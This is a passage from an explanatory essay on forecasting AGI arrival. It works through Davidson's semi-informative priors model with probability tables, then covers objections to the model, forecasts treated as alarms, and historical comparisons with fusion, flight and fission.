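Laplace's rule is the special case where N = 2. The formula lets us compare the chance of AGI within ten years as it looked in 1956 with the chance after seventy years of failure.

| First-trial probability | Chance within ten years, in 1956 | Chance within ten years, in 2026 |
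|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure should matter a great deal to someone who expected quick success, but hardly at all if they expected AGI to take centuries. Davidson concludes that past failure can't by itself justify a very low probability today. Someone who puts the chance at 1% must have thought from the beginning that AGI would take many centuries, or have other evidence.

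#### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson looked for a reasonable first-trial probability by comparing AGI with other achievements.

| Comparison | Evidence | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 11 successes, with a median wait of 75 years | 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on a hopeful one |
| Transformative technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | A high figure would imply an implausible number of breakthroughs in a decade | Below 1/100 |
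| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of a solution each year | About 1/170 |

He considered all four arguments weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. That figure implies a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of work. With no AGI by the end of 2020, it implied a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

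The first comparison is the most relevant, but its list of successes leaves out the fields that never succeeded. Reviewers suggested less flattering comparisons, such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Still, the median of 75 years is evidence against the idea that AI has taken unusually long, since 75 years after Dartmouth is 2031.

A very early start date lowers the estimate only modestly if early years count for less than modern ones. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. If every year since then counts equally, the 4% falls to 0.2%. But technology changed very slowly for most of that time, so a year in the Bronze Age should count for much less than a modern year. When Davidson weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 amounted to between 139 and 220 modern years,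 and the estimate came to about 3%.

#### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. In a second version of the model, a trial is a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, measured in years of researchers' work. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, while the number of researchers in the United States as a whole had grown by 4.3% a year since 1930. A year of AI research therefore counts as about 11/4.3, or 2.6, years in an ordinary field. The 64 years to 2020 become 164 and the 16 years to 2036 become 41, which gives

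41 / (300 + 164 + 41 − 1) = 8%.

In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Between 1956 and 2020, computation became about 100 billion times cheaper, and spending on the largest system rose from an assumed $1 to the $4.6 million cost of training GPT-3. Together, these changes doubled the computation used for the largest system about 59 times. Davidson estimated that five doublings of computation advance AI about as much as one doubling of research, which takes 16 years in an ordinary field. On that basis, the 59 doublings count as about 190 years of failure in an ordinary field.

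He assumed that computation would become another hundred times cheaper by 2036. If the largest training run cost $100 million by then, the 16 years to 2036 would count as 36 ordinary years, giving a 7% chance of AGI by that date. If it cost $100 billion, they would count as 69, giving a 12% chance.

Counting attempts by computation raises the probability because it at least doubles the number of attempts still to come, which is the numerator of the formula. It also raises the number of past failures from 64 to 190, but this increases the denominator by only about a third because the denominator already includes N = 300.

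The start date also matters more here. Davidson considered an argument that nobody could have developed AGI before computers were powerful enough to run something like a human brain for two weeks of testing. GPT-3 used only about 300 times that much computation, so by this argument nearly all the failures before 2020 came too early to count. Giving this idea some weight raised his computation-based estimate to 15%.

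His assumption of low spending has probably already proved wrong. It implied that the largest training run in 2036 would use about 2,200 times as much computation as GPT-3. If computation for the largest systems grew fourfold a year after 2020, close to its earlier rate, it would have passed that level within six years. Faster growth brings more attempts in the coming decade, but it also means developers have already made many attempts without producing AGI.

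#### The result for 2036

Davidson combined the three ways of counting and assigned a 10% probability to AGI being impossible. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with low and high estimates of 1% and 18%. He also calculated that the central estimate would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. By his definition it had not, so 4.6% is now the relevant figure for the eleven years from 2026 to 2036.

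### Objections to the model

The model leaves out progress in AI, so the person in isolation would give the same probability in 2026 whether AI systems were still struggling with simple sentences or were writing most of their developers' code. Davidson did this on purpose, to give people a starting point they could adjust, and he accepts that for some readers progress is the most important evidence. His example is the next iPhone's release date, which nobody should estimate from how long earlier iPhones took once Apple has announced it. AGI has no announced date, but people will still give his 4.6% little weight if they trust measured trends in AI abilities, and more if they think those trends measure the wrong thing.

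The model also treats success as most likely in the first year, although AGI surely had a better chance in 1970 than in 1957. To test how much this matters, Davidson split AGI into several independent parts, all of which researchers must complete, and kept the chance of success in the first century at 25%. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because adding parts made success less likely in the early years and, with the total for the century fixed, more likely later.

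The result reverses if several parts are known to be missing. Under Laplace's rule with a start in 1956, one missing part gives a 20% chance of completion by 2036, two give 4% and three give 0.8%. A sceptic who can name three abilities that AI lacks therefore has a strong argument, provided the abilities are separate. If one method could produce all three, as training on large amounts of data has produced both translation and programming, the chance is much closer to 20%.

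A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a forum version of Epoch AI's explanation, doubted that a "first trial" with a sensible probability means anything, and called the prior useless. The objection has some merit, since nobody can say what the first attempt at AGI was. But the first-trial probability can be restated as a chance of success within a century, which people can at least discuss, though the 25% figure is still a guess.

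A commenter on the forum post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines* argued that the estimate should be higher because interest in AI timing grows as AGI approaches. If the number of interested people grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them live during the last doubling, which takes less than seven years at 11% growth. The argument assumes that a person asking about the timing is a random member of this group, and that the growth ends because AGI arrives. Interest could instead stop growing because people are disappointed, as happened after the first boom.

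Finally, a single figure can hide how little anyone knows. A coin tossed a thousand times and a bent coin never tossed may both get a 50% chance of heads, but only the first figure rests on much evidence. The 8% estimate, like the figure for the bent coin, rests on little evidence, so its range from 1% to 18% matters more than its centre. Decisions need not wait for a better figure. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are.

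### A forecast as an alarm

The calculations so far use only the fact that AGI has not arrived and ignore what forecasters say. The value of a forecast of AGI within ten years as evidence depends on how often forecasters make that prediction when AGI is less than ten years away and how often they make it when AGI is further off.

Take Laplace's 12% and imagine 1,000 situations like the present one. In 120 of them AGI arrives within ten years, and in 880 it does not. Suppose that the alarm sounds 90% of the time when AGI is within ten years and one third of the time when it is not. These rates are illustrations, not measurements. The alarm then sounds in 108 of the 120 situations and in about 293 of the 880. Among all the situations in which it sounds, the share where AGI is near is

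108 / (108 + 293) = 27%.

The alarm has more than doubled the probability, even though it is wrong nearly three times out of four. If it always sounds, whether or not AGI is near, the probability stays at 12%.

The historical record gives a rough idea of how often people forecast AGI within ten years when it is not that close. Every ten-year forecast made from the 1950s to the 2000s has expired, so those six decades can serve as tests. The number of false forecasts in them depends on which disputed and minor ones we count.

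| What counts as an alarm | Decades with a false alarm | Probability starting from 12% | Probability starting from 4.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only clear forecasts by leading researchers | 0 of 6 | 50% | 26% |
| Also McCarthy's reported goal of 1963 and the Minsky quotation of 1970 | 2 of 6 | 27% | 12% |
| Also Simon's "visible future" of 1957 and Goertzel's conditional forecast of 2006 | 4 of 6 | 16% | 6% |
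| Any ten-year forecast by anybody | Probably all 6 | 12% | 5% |

(For the first row, the false-alarm rate is 1/8 instead of zero. Laplace's rule gives that figure after six decades without a false alarm, and a rate of zero would make the next alarm infallible. The last row assumes that the alarm always sounds.)

How much weight today's forecasts deserve therefore depends heavily on whether experts have always promised AGI within ten years. If they have, today's forecasts deserve no weight. If leading researchers almost never said it, the same forecasts could raise the probability to a quarter or a half. The record of who said "within ten years" fits the first two rows better than the last.

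The first row is too favorable to today's forecasters for several reasons. Six decades are a small sample, and a thorough search might turn up more forecasts. Many more people now make public statements about AGI, so at least one prominent person will probably predict it soon whether or not it is near. Stronger commercial incentives may also have raised the rate of false alarms above any in the historical record.

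The choice of alarm can also determine whether the argument raises or lowers the probability of AGI within ten years. One possible alarm sounds only when a broad survey of AI researchers gives a median date within ten years. None of the AI Impacts surveys has set it off, because all of them put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more than ten years away. Someone who trusted this alarm would lower her probability. She should choose an alarm before she looks at the record, so that she doesn't pick the one that gives the answer she wants.

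The 90% figure has no historical basis, because AGI has never arrived and nobody knows whether experts would see it coming. If they would predict it only half the time, the 27% estimate falls to 17%. The closest evidence comes from other technologies.

### Fusion, flight and fission

People often compare AGI with fusion power, which is also supposedly always decades away. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who chaired a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would find a way to control fusion within two decades. More than seventy years later, no fusion power station exists. In December 2022 an American laboratory produced about 3.15 megajoules from a fusion reaction after its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the fuel, but the lasers had drawn around 300 megajoules from the grid.

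Steady, measurable progress can stall before it reaches its goal, as it did in fusion. From about 1970 to the late 1990s, the usual measure of reactor performance improved roughly as fast as computer chips did. The measure then rose little for two decades because the next step required a much larger and more expensive machine. AI could stall in the same way if further progress required more computing power than anyone would pay for.

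But some fusion forecasts depended on funding that never came. An American government plan of 1976 gave dates for a demonstration reactor at several levels of funding, mostly between 1990 and 2005, and expected no reactor at the lowest level. Actual funding soon fell far below what the faster schedules required, so those forecasts were never fairly tested. The same is true of Ben Goertzel's forecast, which had assumed a great effort. Spending on AGI, by contrast, has grown faster than most forecasters expected.

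Some of the people closest to achieving flight and nuclear fission were too pessimistic. In 1901 Wilbur Wright predicted that flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and told a colleague who asked that he meant about 10%. His team produced the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942.

Both stories are weaker evidence than they seem. Wright described his prediction seven years later, in a speech where it made a good joke at his own expense. Fermi allowed a 10% chance, and the fact that one unlikely event happened does not show that he judged badly. His colleague Leo Szilard took the possibility much more seriously at the time, so an outsider in 1939 would have heard experts disagree, as outsiders do about AGI today.

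Such stories are a reason to doubt the 90%, but people repeat them because the errors were so striking, and they cite fusion as an example of optimism for the same reason. To measure the rates, someone would have to list the technologies people hoped for at some past date, including those that never came, and check what experts had said about each.

### How other long-range forecasts turned out

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked a panel of judges to check the list in 2002. The judges thought that fewer than half had arrived on time, but for computing and communications the share was about 80%. Albright attributed the difference to the long, steady fall in the cost of electronics. Kahn and Wiener were too confident overall, but not in the field nearest to AI.

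In 2013 Shannon Fye and colleagues examined a larger set of technology forecasts and found that only the method used and how far ahead the forecasts looked were clearly related to accuracy. Forecasts based on numbers did better than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts did better than long-term ones. This gives some support to people who extrapolate measured trends in AI over a few years, and less to anyone who names a date for AGI decades ahead.

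Neither study supplies a failure rate that one could apply directly to AGI, because most of the innovations on such lists are much narrower and many had working prototypes when the forecasters wrote. Davidson wanted to test his method on things that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century, but left this for future research. AI Impacts found only weak evidence that AI forecasts are less informative than forecasts in other messy fields, and had not measured how accurate those other forecasts are. So the common belief that AI researchers are unusually bad at predicting their own field still lacks the comparison needed to support it.
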